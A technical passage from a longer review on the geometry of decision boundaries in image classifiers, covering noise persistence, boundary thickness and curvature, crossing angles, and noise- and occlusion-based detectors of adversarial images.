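If the boundary is curved, noise parallel to it matters too. Suppose that the boundary bends away from the natural image and around the adversarial one, and let K be the sum of its curvatures over all the directions along it. A sideways step of length u in a direction with curvature κ changes the distance to the boundary by about κu²/2. Gaussian noise takes such a step in every direction at once, with an average u² of σ², so the total change is about Kσ²/2. At distance d from the boundary, the label therefore survives with probability

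Φ(d/σ + Kσ/2) on the natural side, and Φ(d/σ − Kσ/2) on the adversarial side.

This approximation assumes that the bending is spread over many directions and stays constant as far out as the noise reaches. The table gives the 0.7-persistence implied by the approximation when K = 2.

| Distance from the boundary | Flat boundary | Curved, natural side | Curved, adversarial side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.038 | 0.041 | 0.036 |
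| 0.05 | 0.095 | 0.125 | 0.082 |
| 0.10 | 0.19 | no limit | 0.15 |
| 0.50 | 0.95 | no limit | 0.49 |

Very close to the boundary, persistence is almost the same on both sides. A little further out, it rises sharply on the natural side, because stronger noise now tends to carry the copies away from the boundary. In a real network, other class regions would eventually limit it. On the adversarial side, persistence rises more slowly than it would near a flat boundary. The profile is therefore high for most of the natural side, drops steeply just before the crossing and recovers slowly afterward, much like the one Bell and colleagues found.

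The curvature in this example is very gentle. If K = 2 is spread evenly over the roughly 150,000 dimensions of an ImageNet image, the boundary curves in each direction like a circle with a radius of about 75,000, while the distance from an all-black image to an all-white one is only 388. If the crossing isn't very late, the asymmetry is therefore reasonable evidence that the boundary bends towards the adversarial side. It is much weaker evidence for the cones and sharply curved regions that Bell and colleagues propose, because a boundary that looks flat in each direction taken separately could produce the same asymmetry.

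Direct measurements support the direction of the bend, at least on smaller images. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) found that in CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary training, the decision boundary near natural images tends to curve away from them.

### Distances along the line on CIFAR-10

Roth and colleagues examined distance to the decision boundary directly, using a seven-layer convolutional network that correctly classified 93.8% of natural CIFAR-10 test images. They made adversarial images with 20 steps of PGD and a perturbation limit of 8/255, the smallest limit at which nearly every attack worked. They then located the point on each line where the logits of the natural and adversarial classes were equal, and estimated the distance to the nearest boundary of any class by running DeepFool from points all along the line and refining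 each result with a binary search.

On average, the line crossed the decision boundary 43% of the way from the natural image to the adversarial one. The mean l2 distance to the nearest boundary was 0.27 for natural images and 0.37 for adversarial images. The PGD images were therefore well past the boundary, and Roth and colleagues concluded that closeness to the boundary can't explain why adversarial images are detectable.

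These distances are close to what a flat boundary would give. With a crossing at 43%, the adversarial image should be 0.57/0.43, or 1.33, times as far from the boundary as the natural one, and the measured ratio is 1.37. A flat boundary would also make the adversarial images about a third more persistent. Yet on the same network, random noise shifted the class scores of adversarial images in a characteristic direction, which it did not do for natural images. Gentle bending of the boundary over many dimensions could affect the response to noise while hardly changing the distances, because noise samples every direction and distance depends only on the nearest point of the boundary.

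DeepFool can miss the nearest boundary, so its distances are upper bounds. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) also uses adversarial examples to estimate distance to the boundary and treats the results as upper bounds. For the true averages to be in the opposite order, DeepFool would have to overestimate the adversarial distance by at least 37% while getting the natural distance right. That could happen if the boundary were much more irregular around adversarial images, but nothing in the published profile suggests that it is.

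The PGD lines are also longer than they need to be. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, a perturbation within the 8/255 limit can have an l2 length of up to 1.74, which would put the average crossing up to 0.75 from the natural image, whereas DeepFool found a boundary 0.27 away. The PGD lines either cross the nearest boundary at a slant or cross a different one.

Roth and colleagues also followed the line beyond the adversarial image. In an untargeted attack, the probability of the natural class stayed low even at t = 10, ten times the original perturbation. If the adversarial image was in a pocket surrounded by the natural class, the pocket must have been very long in the direction of the attack. They only tracked the natural class in this measurement, so the prediction may have changed from one wrong class to another along the line.

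These results show that low persistence need not come from closeness to the boundary, but they don't rule out that explanation for VGG16 on ImageNet. If BIM crossed the boundary at 43% on ImageNet too, a flat boundary would make adversarial goldfinches more persistent than natural ones, whereas they were 12 times less persistent. But the 43% figure may not hold there, because ImageNet has 49 times as many dimensions and 100 times as many classes as CIFAR-10, and Bell and colleagues targeted particular classes, which can delay the crossing. Repeating the DeepFool measurement on their goldfinch lines would test this directly.

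### Boundary thickness

Persistence and distance depend only on where labels change. A network's probabilities also show how quickly it becomes confident on either side of a boundary. *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models* (Yang, Khanna and colleagues, 2020) measures this with a quantity called boundary thickness.

Let i be the label of the natural image, j the label of the adversarial one, and g(x) = pᵢ(x) − pⱼ(x) the difference between the probabilities that the network gives to these two classes. After choosing two levels α < β, they measure how much of the line lies between them:

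thickness = average of ‖x − x′‖ · (share of t with α < g(x(t)) < β).

The average is over many pairs of images. Most of the experiments use α = 0 and β = 0.75, so the thickness is the distance from the boundary back to the point where the natural class leads by 0.75. These levels cover only the natural side of the boundary. Levels of −0.75 and 0 would cover the adversarial side, and comparing the two thicknesses would show whether the network gains confidence equally fast in both directions.

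For a linear classifier with two classes, the probabilities depend on a single score, w·x + b, and g = 0.75 corresponds to a score of ln 7, or about 1.95. If the line is perpendicular to the boundary and long enough to reach both g = 0 and g = 0.75, the thickness is 1.95/‖w‖. Doubling w and b would halve the thickness without moving the boundary or changing any labels. Unlike persistence, thickness therefore depends on confidence as well as on the position of the boundary. The margin, which is the distance from the data to the boundary, is the special case of thickness where α = 0, β = 1 and each line ends at the nearest boundary point.

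Yang and colleagues trained several kinds of CIFAR-10 network in three ways: without weight decay (a penalty on large weights), with weight decay, and with mixup, which trains on weighted averages of two images and their labels. Boundaries were thinnest without weight decay and thickest with mixup. Accuracy on images with corruptions such as blur, noise and weather effects rose in the same order. In a second experiment, they varied the settings of an adversarially trained ResNet-18. Networks with thicker boundaries were more accurate under attack, and their accuracy under attack fell less from training images to test images. The margin, which they approximated along the attack direction, didn't distinguish the more robust networks from the less robust ones.

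They also altered mixup to thicken the boundary further, by sometimes mixing an image with pure noise that has its own class. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD with a limit of 8/255 rose from 2.0% to 11.7%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 96.0% to 94.4%. The network remained easy to fool, and the experiment can't separate the effect of thickness from the other effects of training on noise.

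A network's boundaries can become thicker without making it more robust, which is a more basic reason to doubt that thickness itself causes robustness. For example, dividing all of its logits by two generally thickens the boundaries but leaves every input's label unchanged. Mixup and weight decay both tend to make networks less confident, which may account for part of the correlation between thickness and robustness. *Complexity Matters* (2024) cites a 2023 study by Kim and colleagues in which none of several proposed measures, including boundary thickness, fully captured robustness. Measuring thickness also requires an attack to supply the other end of each line. *RDI* (2025) notes that most methods based on decision boundaries depend on attacks.

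The measured thickness depends on the choice of that endpoint. When Yang and colleagues drew lines between random pairs of training images with different labels, the three training methods ranked in the same order, but all the thicknesses were much larger. They attribute the increase to lines that cross the boundary at a slant and so have a longer stretch between the two levels.

### The paths that attacks take

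An iterative attack such as PGD doesn't usually follow the straight line from x to x′, because the gradient can change direction between steps. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (August 2026) examined whether the shape of the attack's path indicates how robust a network is.

Durgule trained three versions of a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 greyscale pictures of clothing. One was trained on natural images only, and the other two used adversarial training at l∞ limits of 0.1 and 0.2. For each version, Durgule recorded 20-step PGD paths from 3,000 correctly classified images and measured the loss along each path, the cosine of the angle between successive gradients (1 if the direction stays the same, 0 if it turns by 90 degrees), and the step at which the label first changed. The published path results are for attacks with a limit of 0.1.

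| Training | Accuracy, natural images | Accuracy, attack limit 0.1 | Accuracy, attack limit 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 91.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, limit 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| Adversarial, limit 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

The two adversarially trained networks had similar loss curves, with final averages of 0.388 and 0.440, although their accuracies at the larger attack limit differed by 60 percentage points. Their gradient directions differed far more than their loss curves, with an average cosine at the first step of 0.758 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at 0.2. The more robust network therefore had the less steady path. Durgule concludes that a smooth path describes how the attack's optimization proceeds but does not measure the network's resistance to the attack, and that the step at which the label changes is a better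 guide to resistance.

The argument from the loss curves is weak because it compares paths at one attack limit with accuracies at another. At a limit of 0.1, where Durgule measured the paths, the two networks were almost equally robust, so similar loss curves are unsurprising. The gradient result is more convincing, since two networks with nearly the same accuracy at that limit had very different paths. The step at which the label changes is by definition closely tied to accuracy under attack, so it is not an independent sign of robustness.

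The evidence comes from one small network design and one simple dataset. Durgule also compared networks with one another, not natural inputs with adversarial ones. Even if path shape is a poor guide to a network's robustness, it could still differ between attacks that start from a natural image and attacks that start from an adversarial one.

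## How class scores shift when noise is added

Persistence measures only whether a noisy copy changes label. The logits move well before the label changes, and the direction they move provides extra information. Roth and colleagues based a detection test on their finding that noise tends to raise the score of an adversarial image's original class relative to the wrong class, while it moves a natural image's scores in no particular direction. Their 2019 test caught nearly every adversarial image that PGD produced on ImageNet. The reversal between weak and strong noise in CLIP makes such tests harder to apply to newer models.

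### The log-odds test

Suppose that a network gives the input x the label y. For every other class k, the log-odds are the difference between two logits:

Dₖ(x) = zₖ(x) − z_y(x).

The name comes from softmax, which makes this difference equal to the logarithm of pₖ/p_y, the ratio of the two probabilities. At x itself all the differences are negative, because y has the highest logit. The test has four steps:

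1. Add random noise η to x, run the network again and record the change in each difference, gₖ = Dₖ(x + η) − Dₖ(x).
2. Standardise each change by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. Both come from noisy copies of natural training images of class y, and each pair of classes has its own values.
3. Average the standardised changes over many noisy copies.
4. Compare each average with a threshold for that pair of classes. If any average reaches its threshold, flag the input as adversarial.

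The second step is needed because noise affects some pairs of classes more than others. If noise routinely makes dogs look slightly more like cats, a small shift from "dog" towards "cat" means little, but an equal shift towards "lorry" could be very unusual.

For example, suppose the network labels an image "dog" and the logit for "cat" is 4 lower. Adding noise shrinks this gap to 1 on average, a change of +3. If the same noise shrinks the gap for natural dog images by 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, then this image's change is five standard deviations above the mean. The test would probably flag the image, even though the network may still label most of its noisy copies "dog".

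Roth and colleagues used uniform, Gaussian and Bernoulli (two-valued) noise at several strengths, with 256 noisy copies for each combination of noise type and strength. They ran the test separately for each kind of noise and took the majority result. A single well-chosen combination with fewer copies did almost as well and was about ten times faster. They set the thresholds on held-out natural and adversarial images to maximize the detection rate while keeping the false positive rate below 1%.

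The same numbers also provide a guess at the original class, namely the class whose average exceeds its threshold by the most.

### Why noise undoes part of an attack

The logit of class k is a weighted sum of the features in the network's last hidden layer, zₖ(x) = wₖ·φ(x). The change that the test records is therefore

gₖ = (wₖ − w_y)·(φ(x + η) − φ(x)),

which measures how far the noise moves the features in the direction that favours k over y. An attack has to push the features the opposite way, from the original class towards y. On CIFAR-10, Roth and colleagues found that PGD perturbations moved the features much further than random noise of about the same length, and much more in line with the class weights.

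They suggest that the perturbation overfits to the image it was made for. If x* is the natural image, Δ the perturbation and η the noise, a noisy copy of the adversarial image is x* + Δ + η. This is the same as adding Δ to the noisy natural image, x* + η. But the attack tuned Δ to x*, not to x* + η, so Δ may work less well there.

Suppose the original class leads by a score of 12 on the natural image and the perturbation lowers this lead by 20, leaving the original class 8 behind. On a noisy copy of the natural image, the lead is still about 12, but the same perturbation lowers it by only 14. The original class is then about 2 behind, so the noise has reduced the perturbation's effect but not restored the original label.

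In a linear classifier, a given perturbation changes the scores by the same amount at every input, so natural and adversarial inputs would respond to noise identically and the test could not tell them apart. The test therefore depends on the nonlinearity of deep networks. This nonlinearity may be very slight in any one direction, because noise combines the effects of small curvatures over all n directions, as it does near a gently curved boundary.

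### The adversarial cone

Roth and colleagues also mapped how the probability of the natural class varies around adversarial images. They took flat slices of the input space through a natural image and its adversarial version, with the attack direction as one axis and a random perpendicular direction as the other. Each slice extended one perturbation length beyond each image along the first axis, and about one perturbation length to either side along the second. At each point, they averaged the probability over many random perpendicular directions.

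In the plot, the natural class has a low probability inside a wedge around the adversarial image and a higher probability on both sides. Roth and colleagues call this shape an adversarial cone and describe the adversarial image as "surrounded" by the natural class in a statistical sense. Near a flat boundary, a random sideways step would make almost no difference, so the plot would consist of parallel bands.

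The plot is good evidence that sideways steps weaken the attack. It is less clear evidence that the class region is narrow, because it shows an average probability rather than a label. The probability of the natural class could rise substantially on both sides while the network still mislabeled most points there.

### Which class replaces the wrong one

Roth and colleagues added noise in all directions to adversarial CIFAR-10 images. As the noise grew from weak to moderate, the probability of the natural class rose faster than that of its strongest competitor, but on average it never became the highest. Adding noise and reading off the new label would therefore be a poor way to recover the natural class of adversarial images on that network.

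Bell and colleagues took an ImageNet picture of a goldfinch that VGG16 labeled an indigo bunting after an adversarial attack, and classified 100 noisy copies of it at each noise level. As "indigo bunting" became rarer, "goldfinch" became the most common label again, but only over a short range of noise levels before other classes replaced it. For some other images, the original class never became the most common label again.

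CLIP recovers more often, labelling about 60% of adversarial images correctly under strong noise. The difference probably arises because the noise must be strong enough to disrupt the perturbation but weak enough for the network to recognise the image. In *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019) report that their CIFAR-10 network tolerated Gaussian noise only up to σ = 0.01, compared with 0.1 for a ResNet-101 on ImageNet. Roth and colleagues' attacks on CIFAR-10 changed pixel values by up to 0.031. If Roth's network was about as sensitive to noise as Yu's, it may have stopped recognising the images before the noise could undo the attack.

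### Detection rates in 2019

The log-odds test can work even when adding noise never restores the original label, because it doesn't require the original class to have the highest score. The table shows results on ImageNet for PGD attacks that changed each pixel value by at most 2/255.

| Network | Natural images flagged | PGD images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 1.9% | 99.6% |
| ResNet-101 | 0.8% | 99.8% |
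| ResNet-18 | 0.6% | 99.8% |
| VGG11 | 0.5% | 99.9% |
| VGG16 | 0.3% | 99.9% |

If 100 of 100,000 images were adversarial, the VGG16 version would catch practically all of them and wrongly flag about 300 natural images. About one in four flagged images would be adversarial, compared with fewer than one in fifty in the earlier example.

On three CIFAR-10 networks, the test flagged 93.8% to 99.1% of PGD images and 0.2% to 1.4% of natural ones. Its accuracy depended somewhat on the attack. On the seven-layer network, Roth and colleagues detected 96.1% of images from an l2 version of PGD with a false positive rate of 1.0%, but 91.6% of Carlini-Wagner images with a false positive rate of 4.8%.

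They also trained a simple classifier to infer the original class from the standardised changes. It raised the seven-layer network's accuracy on PGD images from 3.9% to 89.5%, while accuracy on natural images fell only from 93.8% to 93.6%. The direction of the shift therefore identifies the original class in most cases. This supports their explanation more strongly than the detection rates alone, because a test could detect adversarial images through any oddity in their scores, whereas here the scores moved towards the original class.

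These results are dated. The five ImageNet networks are convolutional designs from 2014 and 2015, and the attacks were not designed to evade the test. Detection rates were lower when the attacker planned for the noise.

### Noise combined with the effort to change the label

An attacker can make an adversarial image more stable under noise by pushing it deeper into the wrong class region. Yu and colleagues therefore added a second measurement, the number of gradient steps needed to change the image's label again. Random noise rarely changes a natural image's label, but a deliberate attack can change it in very few steps. An adversarial image just past the boundary should be less stable under noise than a natural image, and one deep inside the wrong class region should take more steps to move out.

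The noise test adds up the absolute changes in all the class probabilities, giving a number between 0 and 2. The second measurement runs PGD on the image twice, once towards a randomly chosen class and once towards any class other than the current one, and counts the steps each run takes. The detector flags the image if the change under noise or either step count is above its threshold.

They compared it with Feature Squeezing, an earlier detector that checks how much applying simple filters to the image changes the network's output. The comparison used a ResNet-101 on ImageNet, with attackers unaware of the test. The table gives detection rates at a false positive rate of 5%.

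| Attack | Largest change per pixel value | Yu and colleagues | Feature Squeezing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.03 | 97.6% | 66.9% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.03 | 98.1% | 30.4% |
| PGD | 0.1 | 89.6% | 57.2% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.1 | 57.0% | 1.4% |

The changes in the last two rows are often visible. The test took about five seconds per natural image, mostly because the untargeted run can need many steps on these images. Yu and colleagues advise against using the test on CIFAR-10, where networks tolerate less noise and natural images lie further from the boundary.

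In *Attack as Defense*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2021) interpreted the step count in the opposite way and flagged images whose labels changed too easily. On ImageNet, the BIM attack needed an average of about one query to change the label of an adversarial image and about four for a natural one. With a cut-off of two steps, they classified 95.2% of adversarial images and 89.6% of natural images correctly. The AUC on ImageNet ranged from 0.96 to 0.996 across four attacks and four ways of counting steps.

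Both readings can be right, because adversarial images lie at different distances past the decision boundary. DeepFool stops almost at the boundary, so one step can be enough to return to the original class. An attack that pushes further can produce an image whose class is harder to change than a natural image's. The result also depends on the target class. Yu and colleagues found that the number of steps to a random class did not distinguish ordinary adversarial images from natural ones, whereas Zhao and colleagues mostly accepted any new label, including the nearby original class.

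Between the two extremes, there should therefore be a depth at which an adversarial image takes about as many steps as a natural one, and the step count alone would miss such an image. Zhao and colleagues' weakest results are consistent with this. On a CIFAR-10 network with 80.3% accuracy, the AUC for FGSM images was only 0.65 to 0.71. FGSM takes one large step and can easily overshoot the boundary, but Zhao and colleagues attribute the low AUC to the poor network, whose natural images were also easy to attack.

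### The strength of the noise in CLIP

All these noise tests treat a large response to noise as suspicious. In CLIP, that works only under strong noise. Malik and colleagues found in June 2026 that under weak noise, the features of adversarial images drift slightly less than those of natural ones. Their main model was ViT-L/14, a large CLIP image encoder trained on the DataComp-1B collection of images and captions. They tested it on eight datasets covering general objects, pets, flowers, cars, aircraft, textures, satellite images and human actions. The main PGD attack ran for 100 steps.

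The curves of average drift against noise level also crossed when the attack targeted only the image features, and in the original version of CLIP. Strong colour or geometric changes had much the same effect as strong noise, so the result does not depend on one kind of disturbance.

Test-Time Counterattack is a defence that perturbs an image to move its features as far as possible from their original position. This usually corrects the classification of an adversarial image but can cause a natural one to be misclassified. To measure how noise strength affects detection, one experiment ran the defence with its original weak-noise test and with a strong-noise test.

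| Images that receive the counterattack | Natural images affected | Accuracy, natural | Accuracy, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 100% | 21.3% | 70.9% |
| Drift below 0.2 under noise of up to 2/255 | over 25% | 61.7% | 69.7% |
| Drift above 0.85 under noise of up to 24/255 | about 10% | 73.2% | 69.6% |

Malik and colleagues don't give a detection rate for adversarial images, but the table implies a partial one. Without a defence, CLIP labels almost no adversarial images correctly, so nearly every one it labels correctly in the last two rows must have received the counterattack. Both tests therefore detected about 98% of the adversarial images whose correct labels the counterattack could restore. The strong-noise test had less than half as many false positives.

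A false positive rate of 10% is still far worse than the 2019 figures for the log-odds test, though the models, attacks and measurements all differ. The researchers also chose the noise level and threshold using results from these eight datasets, which may make the test look slightly better than it is. On ImageNet and four of its variants, switching to strong noise raised the average of natural and adversarial accuracy from 56.1% to 66.2%, so the benefit extends beyond the original datasets.

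Because of this reversal, a test with a fixed noise level can check for the wrong sign, and near the crossing point average drift hardly distinguishes adversarial images from natural ones. Anyone applying such a test to a new model would first have to find where that model's curves cross.

This doesn't necessarily undermine the log-odds test. Drift measures how far the features move, while the log-odds test measures how far they move in particular directions. Weak noise could move an adversarial image's features only a short distance but consistently towards the original class. Checking this would require running the log-odds test on CLIP at the same noise levels.

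Adversarial training is a bigger problem for noise tests, because it largely removes the difference in drift. The two adversarially trained models were FARE, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on adversarial ImageNet images, and DeltaCLIP-L, which was adversarially trained on the much larger DataComp-1B collection. Adding noise also did not improve their accuracy on attacked images. Yet both models are still vulnerable to attack. FARE classified only 25.9% of attacked images correctly, and DeltaCLIP-L 49.9%.

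The averages may include attacked images that the model still labelled correctly, which could explain some of the overlap between the curves. This could matter for DeltaCLIP-L, but it is unlikely to explain the whole result for FARE, which misclassified most attacked images. Adversarial images therefore seem to respond unusually to noise in ordinarily trained models, but not in all models.

### Covering part of the image

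Noise changes every pixel a little. *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (November 2025) instead hides a small part of the image completely. The researchers slide a dark square across a CIFAR-10 image from left to right and top to bottom, and run the network at each position. They then calculate the average entropy of the class probabilities,

H = (1/N) Σᵢ (−Σₖ pᵢₖ log₂ pᵢₖ),

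where pᵢₖ is the probability of class k with the square at position i, and N is the number of positions. Entropy is 0 when the network is certain of one class and log₂ 10, or about 3.3, when all ten classes are equally likely. The test flags an image as adversarial if H is above a threshold.

The table shows results for a ResNet-18 with 96% accuracy, using a 7 × 7 pixel square. The false positive rates follow from the published precision and recall, which are consistent with samples of 100 natural and 100 adversarial images per attack. JSMA is an attack designed to change as few pixels as possible.

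| Attack | Adversarial images flagged | Natural images flagged | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 97% | 5% | 96.0% |
| DeepFool | 95% | 15% | 90.0% |
| FGSM | 93% | 22% | 85.5% |
| PGD | 75% | 23% | 76.0% |
| BIM | 81% | 56% | 62.5% |

With a 3 × 3 square, overall accuracy ranged from 60.5% for BIM to 96.5% for JSMA, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers picked the best threshold separately for each attack, which a real detector could not do without knowing the attack in advance.

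H measures the network's average uncertainty as the square moves, although they present it as a measure of how much the network's confidence fluctuates. If the network switched between two labels and was certain each time, H would be 0. If the square had no effect, H would equal the entropy of the original prediction. Their default threshold of 0.1 corresponds to a confidence of about 98.7% when only two classes are in contention.

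This may explain much of the table. A DeepFool image lies almost on the boundary, where two classes have probabilities close to 50% and the entropy is already about 1 before anything is covered. PGD and BIM usually keep changing the image until the network is confident in the wrong class, and the test does much worse on them. Calculating the entropy of the uncovered images would show how much the sliding square adds.

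The test also performs worse on less accurate networks. With a ResNet-50 that was 79.1% accurate, the test's accuracy on BIM images was only 51.5%. The researchers attribute this to the networks' less confident predictions on natural images, which give those images higher entropy.

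## The angle at which a path meets the decision boundary

How far a perturbation must go to change a label depends on the distance to the decision boundary and the angle at which the perturbation meets it. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction runs almost parallel to any given boundary, which is most of the reason random perturbations must be larger than adversarial ones to change a label. Bell and colleagues found that lines from images to adversarial images tend to cross the boundary more steeply than lines between natural images. Angles are also central to boundary tilting, a theory that attributes adversarial inputs to boundaries that lean towards the data.

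### Path length near a flat boundary

Suppose that a flat boundary lies at distance d from an input, and that a straight path from the input meets it at a crossing angle α, where 90 degrees means perpendicular. The path and the shortest route to the boundary form two sides of a right-angled triangle, so the path has length

d / sin α.

At 90 degrees this is d, at 30 degrees it is 2d, and at 1 degree it is about 57d.

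If v is a unit vector along the path and u is a unit vector perpendicular to the boundary, the angle α between the path and the boundary satisfies sin α = |v·u|, the size of v's component along u. The squares of v's n components add up to 1. If v's direction is random, no component is favoured, so each square averages 1/n and sin α is typically about 1/√n.

| Dataset | n | Typical angle for a random direction | Typical path length |
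|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 2.0° | 28d |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 1.0° | 55d |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 0.15° | 388d |

Half of all random directions lead away from the boundary and never meet it. The path lengths for the other half vary widely, and on ImageNet half of these lengths exceed about 575d.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that the factor of √n also holds for boundaries that bend only very slightly, and found that their estimates fitted several deep networks well. They also considered an attacker who can search only within a random subspace of m dimensions, and for whom the shortest successful perturbation is about √(n/m) times d. When m is 1% of n, this is only ten times d.

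*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) derives the same scaling for other kinds of noise. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) gives a linear example with n = 2,500, in which random noise had to be at least 15 times as long as the shortest adversarial perturbation to change the label 1% of the time.

### How often noise crosses the boundary

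Sutton and colleagues turn this geometry into a bound. If random perturbations come from a ball of radius r around the input, and a flat boundary lies at distance d, each perturbation changes the label with probability at most

½(1 − d²/r²)^(n/2).

For r = 10d, the bound is about 1% with MNIST's 784 dimensions, one in ten million with CIFAR-10's 3,072, and less than 10⁻³²⁸ with ImageNet's 150,528.

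The conclusion that defences based on random noise need exponentially many samples as n grows is justified only if r stays a fixed multiple of d. If r grows in proportion to d√n, as the noise in a persistence measurement does, the bound levels off.

Their experiments drew 2,000 random perturbations per image from a ball ten times the size of a successful attack. The table compares the results with what a flat boundary at the attack's distance would produce. The first three rows give medians over pairs of classes.

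| Dataset | n | Vulnerable images changed by noise, flat boundary | Vulnerable images changed by noise, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 784 | 99% | 57.4% |
| German traffic signs | 2,700 | 0.02% | 36.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.003% | 40.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 150,528 | practically 0 | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 150,528 | practically 0 | 1.4% |

On all but the first dataset, noise changed far more labels than the flat model allows. This is most likely because the one-direction attack overestimates the distance to the nearest boundary. On CIFAR-10, a flat boundary at about 60% of the recorded distance would give an image an even chance of changing label. For the few ImageNet images that changed, the boundary would have to be at about 9% of the recorded distance. That is plausible for images that the network could barely classify, especially because the attack grew in steps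 of about 0.02, so it couldn't register a smaller distance.

Fashion-MNIST departs from the flat model in the opposite direction, with noise changing the labels of only 57% of the images, fewer than the model predicts. If the attack overstated the distance to the boundary there too, correcting for that would raise the model's prediction and widen the gap. A boundary that bends away from natural images could explain the shortfall.

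### Bell and colleagues' measurement

To measure a crossing angle, one needs the normal to the boundary at the crossing point. Bell and colleagues estimated it from samples:

1. Find the point where the line crosses the boundary by repeated halving, to within machine precision.
2. Draw 5,000 points around it from a Gaussian with standard deviation 10⁻⁶.
3. Attack each point until its label changes, and use halving again to find where this short path crosses the boundary. The result is 5,000 points on the boundary itself.
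4. Subtract the original crossing point from each of them and apply singular value decomposition, which finds a set of perpendicular directions and measures how far the points spread along each one.
5. Take the direction with the smallest spread as the normal. Points on a small, nearly flat patch of surface spread out in every direction except the one perpendicular to it.

The last step could be computed to a precision of 0.003. If that figure is in radians, the error is about 0.17 degrees, too small to affect the comparison.

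Bell and colleagues don't name the dataset for this experiment, but it was almost certainly MNIST. Bell's dissertation repeats the account, and its final chapter shows similar angle plots for lines from a natural 4 to a natural 6 and to an adversarial 6. The method would also fail on ImageNet, because 5,000 points can span at most 5,000 of the 150,528 dimensions, which would leave the normal undetermined.

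Bell and colleagues found that lines between two test images and lines from test images to adversarial images both tended to cross the decision boundary obliquely, though the adversarial lines were generally closer to perpendicular. They plot the angles but give no averages, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

In 784 dimensions, a line in a typical random direction crosses the decision boundary at about 2 degrees, so calling a crossing "oblique" can be misleading. A line that crosses at 30 degrees looks slanted, but its component along the boundary's normal is 14 times that of a typical random direction. Lines between images of different classes can therefore be far from perpendicular to the boundary and still point towards it much more directly than noise does.

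The shortest route to a flat boundary is perpendicular, so we would expect adversarial lines to cross more steeply. But many attacks cross at less than 90 degrees because of their design. FGSM changes every pixel by the same amount, so its step only roughly follows the gradient. If the gradient's entries follow a bell curve, the step is about 37 degrees from the gradient and crosses a flat boundary at about 53 degrees. The distances that Roth and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 suggest an even shallower angle for PGD, perhaps 21 degrees if the boundary is flat.

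Bell and colleagues measured the angles to explain why persistence drops at the boundary, and they associate sharp drops with oblique crossings. Near a flat boundary, however, a more oblique crossing makes the drop more gradual. The angle also can't explain why persistence stays low on only one side. Also, the persistence profiles came from ImageNet, while the angles apparently came from handwritten digits.

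Bell goes further and takes the oblique crossings as a sign of sharp corners in the boundary. The angles alone don't support this, because a line can cross a flat boundary at any angle.

### Are gradients perpendicular to the boundary?

Bell and colleagues also report that neither the training gradients nor the adversarial gradients were perpendicular to the boundary. Whether this contradicts basic calculus depends on which gradient one takes.

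On the boundary between classes i and j, the difference zᵢ − zⱼ is zero. A small step along the boundary keeps it at zero, so the gradient of the difference has no component in that direction. Wherever this gradient exists and isn't zero, it is therefore perpendicular to the boundary, however many classes the network has.

Attacks often use the gradient of the loss instead. If the correct class is i and the loss is −log pᵢ, its gradient is

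∇L = Σₖ pₖ(∇zₖ − ∇zᵢ).

At the boundary with class j, the loss gradient's term for j is perpendicular to the boundary, but its terms for the other classes can point in any direction. With only two classes there are no other terms, so the whole gradient is perpendicular to the boundary.

Bell and colleagues give essentially this explanation, and point out that a boundary between two of three classes includes points with probabilities of (0.34, 0.34, 0.32) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). If the gradients of the three logits had equal length and were perpendicular to one another, the loss gradient would meet the boundary at about 61 degrees at the first point and 71 degrees at the second. The angle would be close to 90 degrees where two classes share nearly all the probability. A large deviation from 90 degrees at the crossing point therefore requires at least one other class with substantial probability,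 or other logits with much steeper gradients.

A gradient taken at either end of the line could deviate from the boundary's normal for a different reason, because the gradients of a deep network's logits vary with the input. Computing ∇(zᵢ − zⱼ) at the crossing point would avoid both problems. It would also give the normal directly, which could be used to check the estimate from 5,000 samples.

### Boundary tilting

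A line between two natural images can cross the decision boundary at a shallow angle because the boundary is tilted towards the data. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, argue that adversarial inputs arise from this tilt. Training data fill only a small part of the input space. A boundary can separate the classes well within that part and still, just outside it, pass very close to the data.

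Tanay and Griffin measure the tilt of a linear classifier's boundary against that of the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an input to the class with the closer mean image. The nearest-centroid boundary runs halfway between the two means, perpendicular to the line joining them. The deviation angle δ of another linear classifier is the angle between that line and the normal to the classifier's boundary, so the line crosses the boundary at 90° − δ. If the boundary passes through the midpoint and the means are D apart, each mean lies (D/2)cos δ from the boundary. They show that their measure of the strength of adversarial inputs, which compares each class with its mirror image in the boundary, reduces to δ in this case.

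A two-dimensional example shows how a boundary can tilt without affecting accuracy. The first coordinate is −1 for one class and 1 for the other, and the second is nearly constant, with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 0.01. The boundary is a straight line through the origin.

| Deviation angle | Crossing angle of the line between the means | Distance from each mean to the boundary | Data mislabelled |
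|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 90° | 1 | 0% |
| 60° | 30° | 0.5 | practically 0% |
| 85° | 5° | 0.087 | practically 0% |
| 89° | 1° | 0.017 | 4% |

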